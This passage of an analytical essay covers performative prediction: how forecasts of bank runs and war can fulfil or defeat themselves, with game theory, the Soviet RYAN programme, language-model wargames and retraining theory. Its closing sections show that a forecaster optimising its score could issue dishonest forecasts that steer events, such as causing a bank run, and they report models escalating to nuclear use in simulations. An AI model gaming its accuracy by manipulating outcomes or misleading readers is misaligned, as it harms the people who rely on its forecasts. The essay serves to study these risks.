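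A ministry can make its actions less revealing by taking them routinely. If it met the banks every Sunday, depositors could infer nothing from a meeting, though officials would spend much of that time on banks in no danger. This does not work for rescue loans or guarantees, because a government offers them only when it is worried. The government can, however, announce a guarantee at the same time as the trouble becomes visible. The American authorities did this on the evening of Sunday 12 March 2023, before the banks reopened, whereas depositors at Northern Rock waited four days for a guarantee.

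## Forecasts of war and the decision to strike first

A government that fears an attack has no equivalent of the deposit guarantee it can use against a bank run, and one way to protect itself is to attack first. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He gave the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

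### When striking first pays

Suppose two hostile states must each decide whether to wait or strike. To each, peace is worth 0, striking an enemy that waits is worth −4, a mutual attack −6, and being struck while waiting −10. Peace is the best outcome for both, so neither has a reason to attack an enemy it trusts to wait. If a leader believes the enemy will attack with probability p, waiting is worth −10p on average, and striking is worth −4(1 − p) − 6p, which simplifies to −4 − 2p.

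| Believed chance of enemy attack | Value of waiting | Value of striking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2 | −4.4 | Wait |
| 40% | −4 | −4.8 | Wait |
| 50% | −5 | −5 | Equal |
| 60% | −6 | −5.2 | Strike |
| 80% | −8 | −5.6 | Strike |

If the leader trusts an AI forecaster, a rise in its forecast of war from 40% to 60% is enough to start one, even if the enemy had no plan to attack. The forecast of war would then have fulfilled itself. After the leader's strike, nobody could check a forecast that the enemy would attack first, and the same problem generally arises with warnings that governments act on.

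Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called the threshold the "critical risk". It equals the loss from striking an enemy that would have waited, divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from waiting, rather than striking too, when the enemy strikes. Here the first loss is 0 − (−4) = 4 and the second is −6 − (−10) = 4, so the critical risk is 4/8, or 50%. Ellsberg, then at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, warned that every warning system occasionally produces ambiguous alarms. A state with a low critical risk could rationally attack in response to one.

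The choice of weapons can change the critical risk considerably. Ellsberg favoured missiles on submarines, which survive a surprise attack and so make striking first less attractive. Suppose both states adopt them, so that striking first is worth −6 and being struck while waiting −7. The critical risk rises to 6/7, or about 86%, and neither a 40% nor a 60% forecast leads to a strike. Ellsberg's example of a bad choice was putting American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe, where they would strengthen an American first strike but might not survive a Soviet one. If such missiles lowered the value of being struck while waiting from −10 to −16, the critical risk would fall to 4/14, or about 29%, and a 40% forecast would be enough to start the war.

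### How fear spreads between two sides

Schelling asked whether two rational leaders could frighten each other into war by a series of small steps, and he first answered that they could not. Suppose each state has a 20% chance of attacking by accident or irrationally, and both leaders know this. In the example above, 20% is well below the 50% threshold, so both choose to wait, and each can infer that the other will too. The chance that at least one attacks anyway is 36%, and mutual suspicion does not raise it. But if one side's chance of an accidental or irrational attack rises to 51%, the other strikes to forestall it. The first side can foresee this, so it strikes as well, and war becomes certain.

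Fear can grow gradually when each side relies on an imperfect warning system. Such a system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and for a given amount of money, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A state that feels more threatened will demand less evidence before it launches, which makes a mistaken launch more likely. Its enemy then has more to fear and also demands less evidence.

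Suppose each side raises its own chance of attacking by half a percentage point for every point that the other side's chance rises. A shock that initially adds 1 point to one side's chance eventually raises it by about 1.33 points and the other side's by about 0.67, and then the risk levels off. If each side adds 1.2 points instead of half a point, the risk keeps growing. Schelling's condition for stability is that the product of the two responses must be less than 1, which resembles the condition under which small errors shrink near a fixed point.

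Both states would be safer with less sensitive alarms, but Schelling thought an agreement to make them less sensitive would be hard to enforce. A warning system's sensitivity depends largely on instructions about how much evidence to require, and the other side cannot inspect those instructions. A government that uses AI forecasts could also hide the probability of attack at which it would act. Schelling suggested that the richer side might pay to improve its enemy's warning system, since false alarms on either side endanger both.

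Arms races can follow a similar pattern. Weapons bought for defence are often just as useful for attack, so a country that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less secure, and they arm in turn. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote influential accounts of this security dilemma in the 1970s. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) write in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that Jervis thought the spiral occurred partly because leaders did not understand it. Their own model shows that fully rational governments can be caught in it too.

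In the model, each government knows how willing it is to arm but is unsure how willing the other is. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of governments would arm in any circumstances, and another 3% would arm if they saw at least a 2% chance that the other side would. The chance that a government arms is now 5%, which is enough to make a slightly less aggressive group arm, and so on. Every government may end up arming even though 98% would have preferred that nobody did. The same reasoning can lead depositors to start a bank run.

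The spiral continues until the forecast risk of war reaches 100% if, at every lower risk, the share of governments that would arm in response is greater than the risk. A forecast of 100% is then the only self-consistent one. If only 8% of governments would arm at a risk of 10%, the spiral stops before it reaches 10%.

Baliga and Sjöström found that talking can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, even when promises cannot be enforced, provided that truly aggressive governments are rare enough. Talking does not help if the advantage of moving first is so large that each side would attack an enemy it expected to wait, and it cannot fix a faulty warning system. In the example above, both states prefer peace to a successful first strike, so a leader who reads a 60% forecast may do better to contact the enemy before deciding whether to strike.

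A forecast of aggression can also be self-defeating. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that toughness on one side encourages toughness on the other when the losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, toughness encourages the other side to back down, so a warning of attack could lead to concessions instead of war.

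### Two governments with similar forecasters

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) points out that a government that buys an AI warning system should expect its rivals to do the same. Suppose each side's system wrongly reports a risk above 50% in one crisis out of 100. If the errors are independent, at least one system gives a false warning in about two crises out of 100. If both governments use the same system and the same data, the errors coincide, and false warnings occur in only one crisis out of 100. A single mistaken strike can start a war, so sharing a system is slightly safer in this respect. But when a shared system gives a false warning, it alarms both sides at once, and neither is likely to react calmly to the other's preparations.

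If each government knows that the other has a similar system, a ministry warned of a 60% chance of attack can infer that its enemy may have received a similar warning about it. Even a leader who doubts these forecasts then has a reason to strike first, because the enemy may believe them. The forecasts resemble the public signals in Morris and Shin's work on markets, which people follow partly because they expect others to. Low forecasts can reassure both sides in the same way, so a shared forecaster could also help to keep the peace.

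Each system also has to predict the effect of the other's forecast. Suppose each leader strikes if their system puts the chance of an attack by the other state above 50%, and otherwise each state has a 5% chance of attacking by accident. The forecasts are correct if both systems report 5%, because both leaders wait, and also if both report 100%, because both leaders strike. Two identical systems might settle on the same answer, but, as on the bank-run curve, their accuracy is no reason to expect the peaceful one.

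Two governments could ask the same AI model about the same crisis and get different advice. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models each question five times, with the possible answers in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions about escalating a crisis. The advice also varied with the country being advised. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea. These answers were recommendations, though, and a probability forecast averaged over many runs would probably vary less.

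Similar systems may also be vulnerable to the same deception. Schelling cites Arthur Lee Burns's work on how a third party could provoke a war between two others with an act whose source was unclear. If two governments' systems rely on the same news reports and satellite images, one convincing forgery could alarm both governments.

### RYAN and Able Archer

The Soviet intelligence programme RYAN is perhaps the closest historical precedent for an AI system that warns a government of attack. Soviet intelligence services went on alert in 1981 to watch for American preparations for a surprise nuclear attack (CIA, 1997). They also began RYAN, a new collection programme whose name is a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack". According to the CIA study, the fears behind the programme were more likely genuine than propaganda.

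A special KGB unit managed a computer model for this purpose. Its database had more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government partly declassified in 2015, the model measured the relative strength of the two sides and would warn Soviet leaders if their position had become so weak that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. The model therefore tracked something closer to the payoffs in Ellsberg's calculation than to the probability of an American attack.

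In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces had invaded West Germany and NATO responded with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities. During the exercise the Soviet Union put its air forces in Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge saw signs of unusual Soviet activity and did not respond. The board thought this was the right decision, though the officers had made it by instinct and without guidance. In Schelling's model, a side that does not respond stops the feedback, however nervous its enemy is. The board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

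Historians disagree about how close war came. John Lewis Gaddis, Beth Fischer and many others have treated Able Archer as a dangerous moment, while Mark Kramer, Vojtech Mastny and others doubt that Soviet leaders ever considered a pre-emptive strike. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) used archives from across the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to argue that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" in 1983 and that the alliance's observers watched the exercise calmly. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, had told the head of East German intelligence in July 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. Miles accepts that some Western officials sincerely believed war had nearly broken out, but thinks they were wrong.

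Neither Miles's account nor the board's establishes that a forecast brought the two sides closer to war. RYAN could hardly have pushed Soviet leaders towards war in 1983 if, as Miles argues, it was still a research project. If the board is right that the fear was real, the computer model may only have reflected it, since the fear also had other sources, such as new American missiles and a worsening military balance.

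The board's criticism of American analysts may be more useful to a government that takes advice from AI. Twice in 1984 those analysts stated that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board wanted them to give the probability of each plausible explanation of Soviet behaviour and the risk of wrongly rejecting it. Even an explanation that was probably false could deserve attention if ignoring it might lead to nuclear war. A forecaster that reports only a probability doesn't tell the government how dangerous it would be to wrongly reject an explanation.

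### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

The United States publicly forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine more than two months before it began. In early December 2021, officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. On 11 February 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said an invasion could begin at any time. A week later President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. Russian forces crossed the border on 24 February.

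The public American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine did not prevent the invasion, and there is little reason to think they caused it. In the first-strike example, a forecast starts a war because its reader takes fright and attacks. Ukraine had little to gain from attacking a much larger army first, and the United States had ruled out sending troops to fight. Putin could read the warnings too, but he already knew his own plans. He did learn how much the United States knew, and publicity may have made some pretexts for war less believable, such as the fake Ukrainian attack that American officials accused Russia on 3 February 2022 of planning to film. Nobody can observe whether Russia would have invaded sooner, or differently, if the United States had kept quiet.

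Some friendly governments did not fully believe the US forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine. In late January 2022, President Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting Ukraine's economy. French and German officials were sceptical, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. Even the leaders most directly threatened may therefore doubt a forecast that is correct, public and backed by a powerful government.

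Balakrishnan and colleagues mention reports that an AI system from the company Rhombus Power accurately predicted the invasion. They nevertheless concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, partly because wars are rare and the intentions of individual leaders are hard to model. AI forecasting has improved considerably since then. But even if the system did predict this invasion, that would be little evidence of how leaders respond to such a system.

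### Wargames with language models

Two studies from 2024 tested how language models, now long out of date, behaved when they made the decisions in a crisis themselves. Rivera and co-authors had models control invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and a few games ended in nuclear use, according to a summary by Jensen and colleagues. Lamparth and co-authors compared models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

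In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games, totalling 329 turns, in which pairs of models played the leaders of two nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

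| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents, though it had already chosen extreme actions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but only 17% of the time in games without one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Some of this aggression may come from the games' design, since the models were competing to win and every game produced a winner.

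The games between copies of the same model are relevant to governments that share a forecaster. The game between two copies of Claude escalated quickly and ended after seven turns. The game between two copies of GPT-5.2 lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing. This is weak evidence, since each model played only one such game and the scenarios differed, but it suggests that having the same model on both sides does not by itself determine whether a crisis escalates.

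The models often predicted their opponents well but failed at some of the worst moments. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might conceal a real attack, yet predicted only another threat. GPT-5.2 then chose the most extreme action short of all-out war, and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

Jensen and colleagues used a simpler test with far more data. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, which became 9,514 questions once the researchers varied the countries and the wording. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, how often the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% of answers for the Chinese model ERNIE to 23% for GLM, also Chinese. Most of these answers recommended threats. Three models recommended nuclear threats or use more often when the researchers added that the state's survival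 was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response.

These wargames test models as decision-makers or advisers and do not measure how a forecast affects a human leader. The added sentences about survival come closest, because they change how serious the threat seems and leave the rest of the scenario the same. But a model reads them, and they give no probability. Payne also mentions survey experiments on how people view nuclear threats backed by automated systems, but those experiments concern who controls the weapons, not the effect of a forecast.

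Researchers could directly test whether a forecast of war makes leaders more likely to strike first by giving experienced officials the same crisis scenario, randomly setting the forecast at, say, 40% or 60%, and comparing how many recommend a strike. They could also vary whether the forecast came from an AI system or a human analyst. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find, so the claim that an AI forecast could push a leader into war rests mainly on theory and disputed history.

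### Closed minds and competing forecasts

Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, gives several reasons to doubt that AI forecasts will have such power. One is that leaders often ignore warnings that contradict what they already believe. In 1973 the head of Israeli military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a wargame about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. More recently, according to Brenner, President Trump was certain that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz.

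Even partial distrust of a forecast can keep a leader from striking first. Suppose a leader's own estimate of the risk of attack is 20%, and the leader gives an AI forecast equal weight. A forecast of 60% raises the leader's belief to only 40%, which is below the 50% threshold in the first-strike example. The forecast would have to exceed 80% to make striking worthwhile. Brenner's cases do not show how common such distrust is. They are all famous surprises, and people remember those because someone missed or dismissed the danger.

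Brenner also expects AI systems to compete within governments, in the private sector and between rival states, and therefore to rarely agree. Competition would reduce the influence of any one forecast. If a leader averages five forecasts and one of them rises from 40% to 60%, the average rises by only 4 percentage points. But if the systems use similar models and data, all five forecasts may rise by 20 points, as would the average.

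A leader who already wants to strike may look for a forecast that supports the decision instead of averaging them. If each of five independent systems has a 10% chance of reporting a risk above 50%, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. Brenner also predicts that more advanced AI will be very persuasive and will defend its own point of view. If so, leaders may find its forecasts harder to dismiss than the analysts' warnings they have ignored in the past.

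## What happens when a predictor is retrained on outcomes it influenced

When a government acts on a forecast, it changes the data the forecaster will later learn from. If a warning leads a ministry to guarantee a bank's deposits, the records will show a warning and no bank run. Developers who retrain the system on those records may teach it that similar banks are safe, although only the guarantee saved this one. If the warning leaks and starts a run instead, retraining will teach the system that such banks are dangerous.

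### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field, sets out a theory of this loop. Developers ordinarily look for the model with the lowest average error on data from a fixed source. The paper replaces that source with a distribution map, D(θ), where θ is the set of numbers that define a model and D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people use that model. In the simple case of the reaction function f, the model is a single probability p, and D(p) describes an event that happens with probability f(p).

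A model's performative risk is its expected error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here z is a case together with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss, or penalty, for the model's prediction in that case. The model appears twice in the formula because it determines both the predictions and the events they are about.

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. To check for stability, a developer tests every alternative model on data that the current model produced, whereas checking for optimality would require knowing what data each alternative would have produced.

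Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with biased coins, each marked with a value x of either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. Here μ is the coin's bias without the prediction's influence, and ε is the strength of that influence. With the squared-error score, the performative risk is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The stable model satisfies θ = μ + εθ, so θ = μ/(1 − ε).

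Suppose that μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.2. For coins marked +1, the results are as follows.

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 0.100 | 60% | 62% | 0.2360 |
| Stable | 0.125 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 0.167 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The optimal model has the lowest expected penalty even though it overstates the chance of heads by more than three points, because the overstatement makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

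### When retraining settles down

In the simplest form of retraining, developers release a model, collect the resulting data, fit the best model to those data and release the new model. In the coin example, a model that starts at θ = 0.1 moves to 0.12, then 0.124, and soon reaches the stable value of 0.125.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process always converges to a single stable model if

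ε < γ/β.

The constant ε is the sensitivity of the world to the model. If two models differ by a distance of 1, the data they produce differ by at most ε. The earth mover's distance measures this difference in data by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The constant γ describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model, so the higher γ is, the more precisely the data determine the best model. The constant β describes how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss, and so shift the best model.

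Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size. For a single probability scored by squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition for convergence becomes ε < 1, the same limit on the reaction function's slope as in Banach's theorem.

Retraining can fail to ever settle if any of the theorem's conditions fails. For example, if the ministry guarantees deposits only when the forecast is 50% or more, a forecast of 70% leads to a risk of 10%, and a forecast of 10% leads to a risk of 70%. Retrained forecasts therefore alternate between 70% and 10% and are wrong every time.

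Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a case changes by one unit. In the coin example, if θ stays between 0 and 0.5 so that every forecast is a valid probability, this limit is 0.2 and the actual distance is 0.042. When predictions have little influence, ε is small and the two models are nearly the same.

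### Retraining on the bank-run curve

The bank-run curve fails the convergence condition because it is too steep in the middle. Retraining still converges, to either 10% or 90% depending on the first forecast. The next table shows two forecasters that each use the latest probability of a run as their next forecast.

| Rounds of retraining | Forecast that starts at 50% | Forecast that starts at 70% |
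|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 45% | 74% |
| 5 | 32% | 80% |
| 10 | 12% | 88% |
| 15 | 10% | 90% |

The banks' finances are the same in both columns. Training the first forecaster on data from a calm decade and the second on data from a decade of panics could therefore leave one country with nine times as many bank runs as the other. After 15 rounds, both forecasters would have excellent track records, and neither track record would show that the other outcome had been possible.

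The table assumes that developers can observe the exact probability of a run, but they see only whether each bank had one. Luck in a single round can therefore determine whether depositors end up calm or panicked. Suppose developers start from a forecast of 65% and estimate the probability in each round from 25 similar banks. At that forecast the true probability is 66%, which should lead the forecasts up towards 90%. But there is about a 20% chance that fewer than 60% of the banks suffer runs. In that case the next forecast falls below the unstable point, and the forecasts will probably drift down towards 10%.

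Forecasts of 10% and 90% both have a performative risk of 0.09. Neither is optimal in the technical sense, because a forecast of 100% has the lowest risk on the curve, 0.054. A low performative risk therefore does not prove that a forecast is good for the depositors.

### Why stability is weak comfort

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proved that a stable model can even have the highest performative risk. The paper compares stability to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated and take this as confirmation. In its example, the stable model is the worst one whenever ε is above γ/(2β). Retraining converges as long as ε is below γ/β, so between these two values it reliably leads to the worst available model.

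A yes-or-no event scored by squared error has the same structure as their abstract example. Suppose f(p) = 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5), so each forecast pulls the event's probability most of the way towards itself. Repeated retraining lowers a forecast of 90% to 82%, then 76%, and eventually 50%. The forecast then equals the event's probability, but its expected penalty is 0.25, the highest for any forecast. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have an expected penalty of only 0.1. The earlier limit on the distance between stable and optimal models holds, but it is too loose to rule out a stable forecast with the highest penalty.

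Whether the stable forecast is worse depends on the purpose of forecasting. If the event is a coup, a government would much prefer a forecast of 0% to one of 50%, because on this curve the lower forecast cuts the risk from 50% to 10%. It would not prefer a forecast of 100%, which raises the risk to 90%. Yet performative risk is equally low for the 0% and 100% forecasts, because it measures only how predictable the outcome becomes.

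The results so far require people to react smoothly to forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) drops that requirement. Its method comes from research on forecasting against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. A forecaster who can stay well calibrated against such an opponent can also do so when the public merely reacts. The procedure chooses each forecast so that past errors on similar cases balance out, and the final predictor picks at random among the rules used along the way. Its forecasts pass a chosen set of statistical tests on the data they help produce, even if the government acts only when a forecast is above a threshold.

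Perdomo then showed that such forecasts can be nearly worthless. Suppose an event's true probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast, so no single forecast matches the probability it produces. A predictor that switches randomly between 50% and very slightly more still passes every test that treats almost equal forecasts alike. Its expected penalty is about 0.25, compared with 0.01 for a forecast of 0% or 100%. Perdomo concludes that methods of this kind naturally lead to stability rather than optimality.

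The ministry with a 50% threshold would get even less from such a predictor. To pass the tests, the predictor could forecast just below 50% two-thirds of the time and exactly 50% the rest of the time. The two-thirds of banks left unprotected would face a 70% risk and the others a 10% risk, which averages 50%, as forecast. The record would look sound, but the ministry would in effect be choosing at random which banks to protect.

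### Accuracy against welfare

Góis and colleagues measured how well people fare under a retrained forecaster, using their game about paying to prevent a disaster. The forecaster announces who will pay, and a player who trusts the forecast pays only if the group would otherwise be exactly one contributor short.

Suppose that a group of ten needs at least five members to contribute. If the forecaster names seven contributors, every member expects at least six others to contribute, so nobody does. After retraining, it predicts that nobody will contribute, which comes true in every later round. If it instead names exactly five at the start, the forecast also comes true, and the group has enough contributors. If it names four, the other six contribute, which is enough for one round. But the retrained forecaster then names those six, and nobody contributes from then on.

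If a coin toss determines whether the first forecast names each player, the chance that it names exactly five is about 25%. Otherwise, retraining ends with nobody contributing. In a group of 100 that needs 50 contributors, the chance of lasting success falls to about 8%. Góis and colleagues proved more generally that retraining for accuracy can minimise welfare with high probability, even when an equally accurate forecast would have saved the group.

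Sometimes no accurate forecast leads to a good outcome. Imagine three people in a row, where each end player needs the middle one to pay as well, and the middle player needs just one neighbour to pay. If the forecaster says that all three will pay, the middle player relies on the other two and doesn't pay, which hurts both end players. The only forecast that comes true is that nobody will pay. A false forecast that one of the end players will refuse gets all three to pay. But the middle player can then see that the forecast was wrong, and will trust the next one less.

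Góis and colleagues built this loss of trust into their model and trained a forecaster that took into account how players update their trust. It achieved higher welfare but was somewhat less accurate. They do not regard deliberately false forecasts as ethical, but they point out that a choice remains when several forecasts would be equally correct. If a ministry asks only for accuracy, the starting point of the training determines which of those forecasts it gets.

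### Learning from a world that the forecaster has changed

Governments often try out a system in one region before using it everywhere. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied what such a trial can reveal when people react to the predictions. They found that the more the predictions change the people in the trial, the less the developers can conclude about everyone else.

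In the worst case, people's reactions make the predictions come true in the trial region and false elsewhere. For example, a system that forecasts bank runs might perform very well in a trial region where depositors trust the government, and fail in a region where official reassurance causes alarm. Retraining the system on the trial data would only strengthen false confidence in its forecasts.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their results with German employment records. Job centres use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and the training may then prevent the unemployment. In a sample of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one changed characteristic in their records after 14 days. If developers retrained a model on the changed records, its error in the whole population could exceed its error in the sample by up to 0.3 on the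 logarithmic score, with 95% confidence. That is a large difference, since always answering 50% gives an error of only 0.69. About 0.29 of the 0.3 came from the 3% of people whose records had changed, and only 0.01 from the limited size of the sample. These are worst-case limits, and the real figures may be much smaller.

They advise keeping the model trained before anyone reacted to its forecasts, and using the later data to estimate how strongly people react. A ministry could do the same by storing the first version of its model and recording every forecast alongside the action that followed. Without a record of the actions, later developers could not tell a bank that was always safe from one that a guarantee had saved.

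### Measuring a forecaster's influence

Someone outside a forecasting system can measure its influence without knowing how it works. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define performative power as the largest average change that a forecaster could cause in people's data by switching to a different prediction rule:

P = max over f in F of the average over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

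In this formula, f is a prediction rule, not the reaction function. U is the set of people, F is the set of rules the forecaster could adopt, z(u) is person u's current data, and z_f(u) is what those data would have been under rule f. The investigator must also choose a measure of distance, dist.

A forecaster can reduce its performative risk by fitting the current data better or by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues proved that performative power limits the gain from steering. They also found that competition can reduce this power. In their model, two firms with interchangeable services may have none, while a monopoly can have a great deal. A government that relies on a single AI adviser is more like a monopoly's customer.

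The best field measurement so far concerns search engines. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and recorded about 57,000 clicks over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut the share by 27 percentage points. These figures are lower limits on Google's power, since the company could make much larger changes.

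Whichever result came first got the most clicks, so every order the researchers tried was close to stable. The clicks from any one order would have given little reason to change it. By comparing the orders, the researchers found that Google's own was somewhat better, because its top result drew more clicks in first place than the other results did when moved there.

To measure an adviser's influence on a government, an investigator would first have to decide which alternative forecasts to consider. On the bank-run curve, an adviser that currently forecasts 30% could change the risk of a run by at most 11 percentage points if it could move its forecast by only 10 points, but by up to 70 points if it could announce any forecast.

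The investigator would then need to know what would have happened under a different forecast, and the most reliable way to find out would be a randomised experiment. Suppose a ministry sometimes received a forecast of 35% when the adviser's real forecast was 30%. On the bank-run curve, this would raise the risk of a run by about 5 points, and detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 1,100 crises in each group. If the false forecast were 70%, 14 crises in each group would be enough, but the experiment would cause six or seven bank runs.

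The search experiment also assumed that rearranging one search did not affect behaviour in the next. That assumption would be much less plausible for a government. Depositors who see one bank rescued will think differently about the others, and officials who receive a false alarm may distrust the next warning.

Some easier methods are available, but they measure less. A ministry could vary the forecasts in crisis exercises and record what officials decide, which would show how the adviser influences the government but not how depositors react. If officials always act when the forecast is above 50%, an investigator could compare cases with forecasts just below and just above that line. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention testing for the more basic problem of detecting whether predictions affect outcomes at all.

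### How well the theory fits decisions of state

The theory of performative prediction fits government agencies that make many similar decisions, such as job centres, tax offices and schools, but it fits a cabinet less well. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the theory mainly concerns many individual predictions that each change one person's outcome, whereas earlier economists studied a single central forecast that changed the whole economy. A forecast of war is much closer to what the economists studied.

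A cabinet also makes too few decisions for many of the guarantees to apply. Under Perdomo's 2025 theorem, it takes about 15,300 forecasts to be 95% sure that they pass ten tests to within 10 percentage points. A real system might need far fewer, but no country has had even 100 comparable coups or nuclear crises.

The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, however often people use it. But states and their citizens remember what happened before. After one bank run, a parliament may change the law on deposit insurance, and the old reaction function no longer applies. Rodemann and colleagues use a version of the theory in which past conditions affect present ones, but the rule connecting them must still stay the same. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the search for equilibrium itself and argues that institutions should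 instead keep examining and adjusting how they use their models. This seems right for rare decisions, where a forecaster may never get the repeated trials needed to reach an equilibrium.

Developers can partly make up for the shortage of cases by pooling different kinds of events, but this can hide the influence they want to find. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% risk of unrest in 200 cases. In half of them the warning calms the situation and the risk falls to 20%, and in the other half it inflames the situation and the risk rises to 60%. Unrest then follows in about 80 of the 200 cases, as forecast. The forecaster appears to be perfectly calibrated and to have no influence, although every warning changed the risk by 20 percentage points. Developers could discover this by checking the two groups separately, if they knew which cases belonged to which group.

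## Why scoring for accuracy can reward steering events

Retraining moves a predictor towards forecasts that fit the data its earlier forecasts produced. A predictor that can anticipate its readers' reactions could instead work out what each possible forecast would cause and choose the one with the lowest expected penalty. This performatively optimal forecast is usually dishonest, even under a proper scoring rule, and can be disastrous for the reader.

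### The bank-run curve under squared error

On the bank-run curve, a forecast of p leads to a run with probability f(p), so its expected squared-error penalty is

L(p) = f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = p² + f(p)(1 − 2p).

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the same quantity into an error and an uncertainty:

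L(p) = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

These are the same two terms as for a forecaster without influence, with f(p) in place of the fixed probability q. In addition to reducing the error, a forecaster with influence can reduce the uncertainty by pushing the event's probability towards 0% or 100%.

| Announced probability of a run | Actual probability | Error | Uncertainty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
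| 0% | 8.1% | 0.007 | 0.074 | 0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected penalty. Announcing a certain run has a lower one, because the forecaster is then penalised only in the 5.4% of cases without a run. The best forecast on the calm side is about 3%. A forecaster that minimised its expected penalty would therefore cause a run at a bank that would probably have survived an honest forecast of 10%.

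Changing to the logarithmic score does not help. The best forecast under that score is about 97%, which produces a run about 94% of the time.

### Misreporting and choosing the outcome

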